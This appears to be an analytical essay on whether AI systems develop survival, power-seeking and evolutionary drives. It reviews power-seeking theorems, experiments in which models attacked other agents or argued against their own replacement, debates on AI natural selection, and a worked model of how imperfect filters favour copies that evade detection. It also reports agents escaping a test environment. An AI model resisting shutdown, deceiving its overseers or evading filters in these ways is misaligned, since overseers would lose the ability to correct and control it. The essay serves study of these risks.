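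Bostrom generalised the idea as *instrumental convergence*. He argued that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, including surviving, keeping their goals unchanged, thinking better, developing new technology and acquiring more resources. He combined this with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so a superintelligence could care only about making paperclips. If both claims are true, even a highly intelligent machine could take things that people need, without anything like greed.

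Heylighen rejects both claims. He argues that intelligence cannot work without values, because an agent needs them to decide which of countless possibilities deserve attention. With about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns in a game, chess has 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games. The real world offers far more possibilities. A machine trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to plan for termites, sunspots, burrowing rodents and endless other things. Heylighen thinks this makes the usual stories of AI takeover astronomically implausible.

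The calculation shows that no machine can find a perfect plan, but a machine with an imperfect plan can still be dangerous. Chess computers beat the best human players without examining 4 × 10⁸⁸ games. They rely partly on rules of thumb, such as that losing a queen is usually worse than losing a pawn. "Stay in operation" and "keep some money in reserve" are similar rules, useful in so many situations that an agent can follow them without working out every consequence. Instrumental goals might therefore be more attractive to an agent that can't calculate everything.

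### Three chances in four

A small example shows how survival could be useful for most goals. Suppose that an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose between three others. Nobody knows what it wants, so we treat its liking for each of the four outcomes as an independent random draw from the same range. Each outcome is then equally likely to be its favourite. Three of the four require it to stay on, so its best outcome lies on that branch three times in four. If staying on leads to n possible outcomes instead of three, the probability is:

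n ÷ (n + 1)

With 99 such outcomes, the agent would do best to avoid shutdown 99 times in a hundred.

The result does not depend on the range of values. There are 24 ways to assign any four different numbers, such as 10, 7, 2 and 1, to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest number in six of them, and another outcome gets it in the remaining 18.

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), the computer scientist Alexander Turner and his colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind. Their agents move between the states of a simplified world, receive a reward in each state and always choose the course that earns the most. Suppose one action leads to a set of possible futures, and another leads to a copy of that set plus some extra futures. The theorem implies that the second action is best for most ways of assigning rewards to states. Here "most" means that if we shuffle any assignment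 of rewards among the states in every possible way, the second action is at least as good as the first in at least half of the shuffled versions.

For every shuffled version of the rewards that favors the smaller region, the proof finds a partner that favors the larger one. It does this by swapping the rewards of matching states. A majority of the versions can therefore never favor the smaller region.

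*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that the result holds for both patient and impatient agents. For a small world with one "off" state and three others, as in the example above, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the share from at least half to at least three-quarters. It also suggests that perhaps only one reward assignment in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) emphasises that these tendencies come from symmetries in the agent's surroundings, not from imagining the agent as human. Fear and ambition play no part in the proof, and an agent whose favourite outcome was shutdown would accept it.

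### A trained machine's preferences are not random

The most obvious objection is that companies do not choose a machine's goals at random. They train it for particular tasks and can also train it to accept shutdown. Suppose this training works in 99 cases out of 100 and leaves the agent's preferences random, as in our example, in the remaining case. The agent would then prefer to stay on in only 0.75% of cases, instead of 75%. The risk now depends mainly on how reliable the training is, which we cannot learn by counting possible goals.

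The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, calls this a fair concern but sets it aside, because he thinks the case for convergence is weak even if a machine's desires are random. He represents desires as a function that assigns a number to every possible world, and asks which choices a perfectly rational agent would make more often than chance. He finds that the agent tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires or give it more choices later. But he finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

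Gallow's result is compatible with the example. If the agent had to choose between shutdown and one particular alternative, random preferences would favour each half the time. Staying on has an advantage only because the agent can then choose among three outcomes, which is Gallow's bias towards later choices. Gallow adds, in a reply to critics in *Instrumental Convergence?*, that acts with more choices after them also tend to leave more to chance, which counts against them. He does not know which bias would be stronger in a realistic decision.

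An agent also won't necessarily pursue everything that would be useful to it. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values his time more than the money. A machine that has to fetch a quart of milk as fast as possible would only slow itself down by gathering resources first. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad likewise distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it.

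We can add this cost to the example. Let the agent's liking for each outcome be a random number between 0 and 1, and let resisting shutdown cost it an amount c. It resists only if its favourite of the three "on" outcomes beats shutdown by more than c, and the probability of that is:

3/4 − c + c⁴/4

When resistance carries no penalty, the agent resists in 75% of cases. A penalty of 0.2 lowers this to 55%, and a penalty of 0.5 lowers it to about 27%. These figures also depend on the draws being independent, but an agent probably values similar outcomes similarly. If the three "on" outcomes were almost the same, an agent that disliked one would probably dislike them all, and the probability of resistance without a penalty would fall from 75% towards 50%.

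Defenders of convergence have replies. Gallow answers critics of his random draws by asking which probabilities they would use instead, and the same question can be put to anyone who says training makes dangerous goals unlikely. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers* extends the theorem from perfectly rational agents to any decision-maker whose behaviour can be steered towards different outcomes by changing some setting, which training can do. But it still counts all possible settings, while engineers choose only a few.

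A better reply is that convergence does not require random goals, because we can ask of any one goal whether survival would help to achieve it. A machine that has to keep a city's water safe for ten years has a reason to stay in operation, even if its makers chose that goal with care. Whether it acts on that reason depends on what else it values, how much it would lose by resisting shutdown, and whether it expects a replacement to do the job. This argument applies to the long-running agents that companies want to sell, though it gives no basis for predicting what most possible minds would do.

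Philosophers dispute some items on Bostrom's list for other reasons. Gallow agrees with Bostrom that a rational agent would tend to preserve its desires. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), argues that being rational about means does not require an agent to keep its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic problem. Convergence arguments need an account of what it means for an act to "promote" a goal, and the paper argues that the existing accounts are inadequate.

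### Motives learned from human writing

Language models could acquire something like human drives in a different way, by learning from human writing. A company first trains a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text written by people. To predict a novel well, the model must learn that people who face death usually plead, fight or run. The company then trains the model further with feedback, so that it answers like a helpful assistant. By then the model has learned in detail how hungry and frightened people talk and what they do next, without needing to feel hungry or afraid itself.

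Heylighen expects learning from human writing to work in our favour, because it gives a model our moral values along with our knowledge. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will probably continue with "wrong", since most writers think so. He argues that public documents seldom contain plans for murder or theft, so a model asked to improve a paperclip factory would never suggest using human bodies as raw material. On this view, the orthogonality thesis does not apply to such a model.

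But human writing also describes the motives that worry Heylighen. He says that history is full of wars, coups and poisonings, so history books must be too. A model that can continue an essay on ethics can also continue a biography of Nero, and the motives that appear depend on the kind of text the model infers it is writing. Later training may make the motives of a helpful assistant much more common without removing the others.

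If a model behaved as though it feared death, the behaviour would have an indirect evolutionary origin. Natural selection gave our ancestors the fear, people wrote about it, and the model learned from what they wrote. Evolution would never have acted on the model itself, and the behaviour need not serve the function that the fear served in our ancestors.

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) looked for such tendencies by running language-model agents without a task. Over 18 runs, the agents' behaviour followed patterns that differed from model to model. The study attributes these patterns mainly to training on human text rather than to self-awareness. The differences between models fit that explanation, since companies train their models differently, but they are harder to reconcile with a drive that every capable agent would develop.

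### Looking for a survival instinct

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested eight language models in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a well-known 1990s simulation of artificial societies. The agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stand still, gained 50 from a square with food, and died if it ran out. It could also share energy with its neighbours, kill them and take their energy, or use 150 units to produce an offspring. The agents' prompts contained these rules but no instruction to survive.

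When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially. This part of the study used no other model. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the behavior may reflect an intrinsic drive to reproduce. But the instructions listed reproduction as one of a few possible actions, and each agent saw a status report that listed its descendants. The agents may have tried reproduction because it was a listed option, without having any drive to reproduce.

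They then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Either agent could live longer by killing the other. In a separate test, they told an agent to collect treasure in the north, either along a safe path or across poison that would soon kill it. The table shows how often the agents attacked, with and without a sentence telling them they were players in a simulation game, and how often they followed the order to collect the treasure.

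| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Followed the order on the safe path | Followed the order through poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
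| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Some attackers were polite, including one that sent its neighbour the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, gave energy away in 83% of its trials.

Masumori and Ikegami take these results as evidence that models absorbed survival instincts from human writing. But the samples are small. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one-sixth, and the spread of the other figures also fits six trials per model, so GPT-4o's 83% probably means five attacks in six trials. Even if the extra sentence had no effect, samples this small would show a fall at least as large as the one from five attacks to one about 4% of the time.

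The models' behaviour was also inconsistent. If a strong drive to survive explained the attacks, the models that attacked should also have avoided the poison. GPT-4o did both, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials and still walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually gave away its energy, yet it mostly refused to cross the poison. The refusals can also be explained without a survival drive, since an agent that expected to die on the way might reasonably have concluded that it would never bring back the treasure.

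The effect of the "game" sentence is hard to interpret because at least two explanations predict it. Masumori and Ikegami argue that GPT-4o attacked less when told it was in a game because its usual attacks reflected a survival instinct rather than game-playing. This is possible, since people also care less about dying in a game. But the sentence could equally have changed the kind of story the model was continuing, from a struggle for life to a friendly contest.

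### Does a model defend itself or its role?

A larger experiment measured self-preservation without asking models about their feelings. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 scenarios in which an organisation must decide whether to replace one AI system with another. In each, the new system scored better on average, by up to five percentage points. Each model faced every scenario twice, once as the old system and once as the proposed replacement, with the same scores both times.

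A model that judges the improvement too small to justify switching should recommend keeping the old system in both roles. Migliarini and colleagues therefore counted only the cases in which a model recommended keeping the old system when it played the old system and installing the new one when it played the new one. They call the proportion of such cases the self-preservation rate. Among 23 models, it ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 models scored above 40%. When playing the old system, many models cited switching costs and operational risks that were not in the scenario, but they dismissed the same costs as negligible when playing the replacement.

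These reversals were most frequent when the new system was less than two points better, which made excuses easier to find. They persisted in a variant where the old system was more likely to write malicious or vulnerable code. More time to reason usually reduced the rate. In Qwen3-8B, a small model, it fell from 85.6% with reasoning off to 41.6% with it on.

A model could score 100% without any drive to survive, though, by arguing as a lawyer does for whichever side it is assigned and reversing its arguments when the assignment changes. The models might have been doing this for the system they had been told to represent. To check whether the results reflected noise or caution, Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to judge the scenarios as outsiders. Models in the role of the proposed replacement mostly agreed with the outsider's judgments, while models in the role of the old system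 often did not, at least in the models with the highest rates. The bias therefore came mainly from defending the system already in use.

This is evidence that the models weren't simply arguing for their own side, which should have distorted their answers in both roles. But people expect incumbents to defend their jobs more fiercely than applicants attack them, and the models may have reproduced that expectation from human writing. A further control could be to have a model speak as a human adviser who works for the old system's supplier and would keep her job either way. If the model invented the same switching costs in that role, a drive to survive would be an unlikely explanation.

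Changes to the instructions had large effects. In the version of Qwen3-30B that answers without long reasoning, the rate fell from 76.6% to 67.9% when the researchers described the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one, and to 32.1% when they told the model to accept replacement. In the version that reasons at length, the same instruction reduced the rate from 33.2% to 3.2%. Migliarini and colleagues think the remaining bias shows a robust objective that competes with instructions, but a model that follows instructions unreliably could produce the same figures.

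A low score does not necessarily show good judgment either. In trials with real models' names and test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with worse scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its own successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. This looks like loyalty to its own model family. It may come from knowledge of which products normally replace which, or from deliberate training. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

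Other experiments try to elicit thoughts that a model's public answers might hide. The main prompt in *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes a scenario, offers two choices and asks the model for both "superficial" thoughts, which users will see, and "true inner thoughts", which supposedly nobody will ever know. A second prompt then asks an AI judge whether self-preservation drove the final decision. Because the first prompt asks for secret thoughts, the model may invent them as a novelist would for a character, drawing on the many novels in its training data.

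Experimenters have also reported models trying to escape human oversight, though critics attribute some of this behaviour to unclear instructions. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of dangerous abilities and tendencies, two of which concerned self-preservation. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", a judgement of the evidence's quality rather than the probability that the tendency exists. Both studies put models in artificial crises and strongly emphasised the models' goals, so Uuk and colleagues could not rule out that the models were role-playing or following instructions. The review covered models released up to mid-2025, and later systems could behave differently.

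A machine with real powers can do as much damage playing a role as acting on a motive of its own. An actor who fires a loaded gun at someone on stage can kill them whether or not he is angry. Likewise, a model that controls a company's servers and starts playing a character desperate to survive could copy files or block its operators without fearing anything. The distinction still matters for prevention, because describing the situation differently might be enough to end the role, whereas a goal of the model's own would persist across situations.

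### Which drives would machines share with us?

Machines resemble living things in some ways because they imitate human writing. An agent that apologises before it kills for energy is probably repeating how people explain a desperate act. The pattern has a history in human evolution, but the agent may have no corresponding need. Machines can also pick up moral sympathy and generosity from the same writing, so imitation does not favour aggression in particular.

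Other resemblances are convergent. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to move quickly through water, although their last common ancestor looked nothing like a dolphin. Similarly, an animal and a long-running machine could both protect themselves, store energy and keep their options open, because these things help with many tasks. This is plausible in theory for machines with long-term goals, but experiments so far have not established it, partly because human writing already contains all the same behaviour.

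Other resemblances are only apparent. An AI may reproduce because its instructions list that as an option, or argue for a system because a prompt assigns it that role. Such behavior can look like a biological drive without being a lasting disposition. Similarly, Heylighen notes that when a chatbot writes "that makes me feel anxious," the remark does not change how the model responds to its other users.

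Experiments could separate these cases by changing one thing at a time. If a machine protects itself only until its task is complete, like the robot on the volcano, survival is an instrumental goal. If it becomes indifferent to shutdown when the same facts appear in a different kind of story, it was probably playing a role. If it resists shutdown across many tasks and descriptions, even when resisting serves no other goal, it has something much closer to a biological drive, whatever the drive's origin.

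Dominance for its own sake is the drive least likely to be convergent. Resources and survival help with many goals, but outranking others helps only when their obedience is useful. A machine that could get what it needed by trade would gain little from outranking anyone. The astronomer Milan Ćirković has similarly argued that postbiological civilisations need not share our ancestors' urge to expand. A machine that wanted to outrank others even when doing so brought no other benefit would probably have learned the desire from us or acquired it through selection among machines.

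## Would natural selection act on artificial systems?

A machine could leave copies, some of which might differ from it, even if it had no desire to outrank anyone. If those differences affected how many further copies each one left, the population would change in a direction nobody chose. Whether AI systems form such a population depends on what counts as a copy, because people and programs copy several parts of an AI system separately.

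| Part of the system | Where variation comes from | What a copy inherits | What decides which variants spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a network learns in training | Further training, or merging two models | Almost everything the model can do | Companies' tests, sales and downloads |
| Prompts and stored notes | Editing by people or other models | The exact wording | Test results and reuse |
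| An agent's program code | Rewriting by engineers or by an AI | The program's working parts | Benchmarks and usefulness |
| Designs and training methods | New ideas, and ideas from competitors | The method, without the learned behaviour | Published results and commercial success |

Training a single network adjusts one set of weights to reduce the network's errors. This is not natural selection, because there is no population of competing networks. Selection occurs afterwards, when people keep some models and drop others.

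AI systems differ mainly because people or other programs change them on purpose. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich note that even after cells repair their DNA, up to one copying error remains per ten billion letters. Computers can copy a file with no errors, and selection cannot act on identical copies. Most computer viruses therefore multiply without evolving, and a million identical copies of a chatbot would not evolve either.

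A new AI model might combine one company's weights, a training method from a competitor's paper and examples written by a third company's model. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) counts all of this as inheritance, since the mathematics of selection requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones. Boudry and Friederich reply that selection weakens when features move freely between lineages. That is true of selection on whole models, since a failing company can save itself by borrowing a successful feature, but the feature still spreads.

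Unequal copying is easy to find. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Chrome attracted users with better features, competitors imitated it, and Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022. Customers choose among AI models in much the same way, so AI already meets the three conditions, at least loosely. But domesticated plants and animals, such as wheat and pugs, also meet them, and the main dispute is over which traits this selection favours.

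### Why competition might favour selfish machines

Hendrycks argues that competition among companies and armed forces will favour selfish AI. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. For example, a lion that knows nothing about genes can still spread its own by killing another male's cubs, because it can then mate with their mother sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would therefore not last long.

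Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agent not to get caught. The two agents behave alike on most days, but when a profitable crime is unlikely to be discovered, only the second agent can commit it. That agent therefore earns slightly more, and other companies adopt it. Selection could also favour agents that are hard to switch off, even if nobody wants them to be. If a company can remove one agent in a minute but would have to rebuild its accounts department to remove another, the second is more likely to survive the next round of cuts.

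Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI less safe. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched 200 million moves a second using rules that engineers could inspect. Later systems taught themselves and were far more versatile but much harder to understand. He expects companies to keep accepting less understanding in exchange for more versatility, and he expects AI to change quickly because it could go through many generations in minutes.

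Natural selection also produces cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that cooperation would protect people. Animals often help partners who help them in return, but people may eventually have little to offer an advanced AI. Animals also help their relatives, but an AI's closest relatives would be other copies of itself.

To show that none of this depends on biology, Hendrycks cites the *Price equation*, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

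Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The covariance (Cov) term is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term measures how the trait changes between an individual and its copies, averaged over all the copies.

Suppose that half of a company's agents resist shutdown in 10% of tests and the other half in 20%. If agents in the first group leave one copy each and those in the second leave an average of 1.1, selection raises the average rate of resistance from 15% to about 15.24% in one generation. If engineers then retrain every copy and lower its rate by half a percentage point, the average falls to about 14.74%. A bad trait can therefore become rarer even when competition favours it, as long as people correct it faster than selection spreads it.

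### Selection by breeders

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but they argue that Hendrycks draws conclusions that hold only for *blind* selection, in which nobody chooses which variants reproduce. Dog breeding also meets the minimal conditions, because dogs vary, inherit their temperaments and leave unequal numbers of puppies. Yet people have bred many kinds of dog for obedience, often by killing dogs that bit someone or preventing them from breeding, and the resulting dogs are the opposite of selfish.

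On this account, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and it "goes feral" if it regains control. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated, because people decide which models to develop and release. Domestication does not make them safe, since an army could breed AI systems to kill, just as some people breed dogs to fight.

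Companies under pressure from competitors may still release products that none of them would have chosen to make. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has made other dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete for passengers who are afraid of crashing, and Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and engineers do not fully understand how it works. But early farmers understood nothing about genes either, and although some of their crops were poisonous, none developed a drive for power.

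The comparison with airlines works best when an AI system's failures harm its buyer. A plane crash harms the airline because it kills the airline's own customers. But if an AI sales agent deceives people into signing bad contracts, its owner profits and may buy more agents like it. A market could therefore favour AI that serves its owner even when this harms other people, and such systems could do great harm while remaining under their owners' control.

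An intelligent machine might also work out which traits its breeders wanted and fake them. Boudry and Friederich consider this argument nearly circular, because a machine has no reason to hide selfishness unless it is already selfish. They also say that a Darwinian explanation would need deception to build up over many generations without the designers noticing. But a model could first pick up a little deceptiveness from human writing rather than from selection, and tests that removed the obviously deceptive models would leave the subtler ones to be copied. This is possible in principle, though nobody has documented such a build-up.

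### "Evolvable AI"

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think Boudry and Friederich are too reassuring. According to the abstract of their paper *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, AI is evolvable when its components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In a *breeder* scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises in an open environment, and whatever is good at spreading and persisting becomes more common.

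Most existing examples belong to the breeder scenario. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes several from the paper. In Promptbreeder, researchers repeatedly vary the instructions for a language model and keep those that work best. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations, and these programs reproduced some known core ideas of machine learning.

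Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some newer methods are getting closer to an ecosystem. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, takes an AI agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests it. Some new versions are better at rewriting code, which helps them produce the next generation. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still breeding, though unusually automated, because success on programming tests chosen by people largely determines which agents reproduce.

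Variation in AI could also be much less blind than mutation. An agent's copies can inherit what it has learned if someone saves its notes or updated weights, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit his muscles. Developers can combine useful changes by merging models or by attaching adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. A language model could work out which ability it lacks and look for code that provides it. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria that acquire antibiotic resistance by taking genes from unrelated bacteria rather than through their own mutations.

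A population could adapt far faster if a language model proposed the changes than if they were random. Suppose a population tries 1,000 new variants in each generation. If one random change in a million is useful, a useful variant appears about once in 1,000 generations. If one in a hundred of the model's changes is useful, about ten useful variants appear in every generation.

Boudry and Friederich think intelligent design of this kind makes AI evolution less Darwinian, while Müller and his co-authors think it makes that evolution more dangerous. Both views can be right, because designing a variant does not give the designer control over what happens to it. People who write computer viruses plan each version carefully, but its survival depends on antivirus software that other people write.

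### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also think the comparison with farm animals fails. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why. Farmers selected for traits that do not help an animal escape, such as milk yield in cows, and thousands of years of breeding made livestock easier to control. AI companies select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive its owners or escape from them.

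Boudry objects that people have spent decades making chess computers stronger without making them harder to control. He is right that ability does not produce a desire to escape. But a chess computer's abilities are of no use against its operators, whereas an AI agent that is good at programming and managing networks has the skills it would need to escape. Selecting for those skills makes any accident or hostile instruction more dangerous, even if the agent has no desires.

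Better control would require better tests, but testers can observe only a system's behaviour. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that this makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a model did something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, it would pass all of 1,000 tests about 90% of the time. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders always selected by outward traits without knowing the mechanisms underneath. But once other people have copied a faulty model's weights, a company cannot recall it as easily as a farmer can dig up a field of poisonous potatoes.

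A replicating system could cause harm without being very intelligent. The rabies virus has no brain, but it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria were the first microbes to fill the air with oxygen, which made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier forms of life. According to the institute's summary, an AI system that copied itself efficiently would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. This prediction assumes that nobody would stop the system, which depends on how good the controls are.

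### How an imperfect filter can breed escape

Suppose that 1% of a population of programs copies itself 10% faster than the rest. The ratio of fast to ordinary programs starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation, so the fast programs make up half the population after:

ln 99 ÷ ln 1.1 ≈ 48 generations

If a filter deletes a fraction f of the fast programs' copies in each generation, their fitness relative to the ordinary programs becomes 1.1 × (1 − f). This is below 1 if f is more than 1/11, or about 9.1%, so a filter that catches only one copy in ten can reverse the outcome. A filter that deletes 5% only delays the takeover, from 48 generations to about 104. If the filter also deletes 3% of the ordinary programs by mistake, it has to catch more of the fast ones, nearly 12%, to reverse the outcome.

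A filter can still work if it misses copies at random, because it has another chance to catch their descendants, but it will fail if it misses the same kind of copy every time. Suppose there are 990,000 ordinary programs, whose number stays constant, and 10,000 fast ones. The filter deletes 20% of the fast copies it recognises, but ten of the fast programs have a heritable feature that makes them look ordinary.

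| Generation | Fast programs the filter can recognise | Fast programs it cannot recognise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,990 | 10 |
| 16 | 1,292 | 46 |
| 32 | 167 | 211 |
| 64 | 3 | 4,460 |
| 121 | 0 | 1,020,000 |

Over the first 32 generations, the number of fast programs falls from 10,000 to fewer than 400. This decline is misleading, because the filter is removing the competitors of the programs that can evade it. Those programs then spread at the full 10% advantage and make up half the population after 121 generations. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this to the evolution of antibiotic resistance. They conclude that unless control over reproduction is perfect, it will select most strongly for the ability to escape.

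The table assumes that nobody improves the filter. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a global catastrophe. In the example, the hidden programs still make up less than 0.5% of the population after 64 generations, so an alert defender has time to respond. That time is about two months if each generation lasts a day, but about an hour if each lasts a minute, in which case people would need automatic defences.

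### Parasites in digital ecosystems

In experiments, simple programs have evolved without anyone choosing which ones survived. In the early 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated world in which self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time. He started with a program of 80 instructions, and parasites of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the code for copying themselves and used their neighbours' code instead, and their small size let them multiply quickly. The Brighter Side of News reports that their hosts evolved resistance, and that other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites. Some programs began to cooperate, and cheats invaded them.

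Ray's parasites are an exception to a rule from von Neumann's theory of self-copying machines. His machine had a blueprint, the parts needed to build and copy itself, and room for additional parts. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a change to an additional part can pass to the offspring, while damage to the copying machinery makes the machine sterile. The parasites lacked the copying machinery but flourished because they could use their neighbours'. An AI agent that couldn't do everything for itself might likewise spread if it could get people or other programs to do the rest.

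In a later system, Avida, each program has its own protected memory, and researchers reward programs for solving logic problems. *The Stacked Autoencoder Evolution Hypothesis* (2026) credits Avida with detailed insights into how accumulated mutations produce new behaviour. Parasites had arisen on their own in Tierra, but Avida's protected memory prevented this, so researchers introduced some deliberately. Conflict between these parasites and their hosts repeatedly led to more complex functions.

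Selection can produce mutual dependence as well as cheating. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), researchers disabled an operation that let programs steal, and some programs evolved to depend on one another for copying. The rules of an environment can therefore change which strategies succeed, even if nobody selects the winners.

Fixing the method of copying seems to have a smaller effect. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) compared programs that had to evolve their own means of replication with programs that the system copied automatically. Both kinds solved the same tasks, but the self-replicating programs reached each solution from a wider range of ancestors. If this applied to AI, people who controlled copying would narrow the paths evolution could take but would not stop it.

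Evolution can also stall when nothing dies. In *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, one population on a grid kept losing cells, and the empty spaces allowed varied lineages to survive. Another population filled the grid and settled into stable colonies with the same genetic code. For AI, continued evolution depends on whether new variants can get computing time. Old models block them by occupying all the available chips, not by being stored on a disk.

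All these simulations are tiny, and the programs in them are much simpler than a language model. Those in the digital soup were only 32 bytes each. Tierra shows that parasitism can arise without intelligence or bad intentions, but not how often it would arise among commercial AI agents.

Boudry takes some comfort from the fact that real parasites almost never wipe out their hosts. But this is less reassuring for parasites that infect many species, because they can survive the loss of one. Chytrid fungus infects hundreds of amphibian species and has driven dozens of them to extinction. An escaped AI would depend on people to run power stations and chip factories, so killing them would also destroy the AI unless machines could already run industry themselves.

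### Can AI systems copy themselves?

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* describes a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans, and replies that this cannot happen unless computers learn to replicate without any human help. But selection does not require such independence. Wheat has evolved a great deal even though it depends on farmers to sow it. Self-replication matters because it would let a population escape its breeders' control.

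Whether AI systems have self-replicated depends on what the term includes. In April, according to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and his co-authors wrote that no known AI agent was capable of full self-replication. In their July reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues wrote that AI systems had already replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and had made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They cited preprints from 2025 and 2026.

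These statements are compatible if "full" self-replication means surviving independently. Keeping a population of copies going for months would take more than copying a model's files to another computer and running them. The copies would also have to find more computers, pay for them or steal access, repair faults and avoid deletion. A leading AI model also needs a lot of expensive hardware, so it has fewer places to hide than an ordinary computer virus.

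Commenters on Boudry's essay pointed to a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. One commenter described their behaviour as functional self-preservation and replication. METR reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The incident is strong evidence that a company can lose control of its agents, but not evidence of natural selection, which would require altered copies to pass on their differences and compete over several generations.

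### Is the market for AI breeding, open selection or both?

The market for the largest models looks mostly like selective breeding. A few companies decide what to train and release, and they discard versions that fail their tests. Selection among finished products is also slow. If each generation were a new release and lasted six months, a variant with the 10% advantage in the earlier example would take 24 years to grow from 1% of the market to half. A competitor could copy the variant's best feature long before then.

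Anyone can download and modify open-weight models, and many people copy, merge and retrain them for their own purposes. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that this looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. A company might select a model for obedience, but a social media platform might then select modified versions that hold users' attention, and criminals might select versions that evade filters.

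Boudry replies that it is still breeding when many people do the selecting. No central authority planned medieval crops or dog breeds, and thousands of people with different tastes may pull AI in different directions instead of producing one selfish type. He argues that if criminals breed harmful AI, the harm comes from their intentions, just as tobacco companies are responsible for making cigarettes more addictive.

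However, people can select for one trait and get another with it. Poultry breeders selected for fast growth, and many of their chickens also had weak legs. If a company runs a hundred trading agents and copies the ten that earn the most, it is deliberately selecting for profit. It is also selecting for whatever those ten did to make the money, including any fraud it failed to notice. People control which agents are copied, but they select for the fraud unintentionally. Today's market is both breeding and open selection in this sense, and more testing would move it towards breeding only if the tests covered how the agents got their results.

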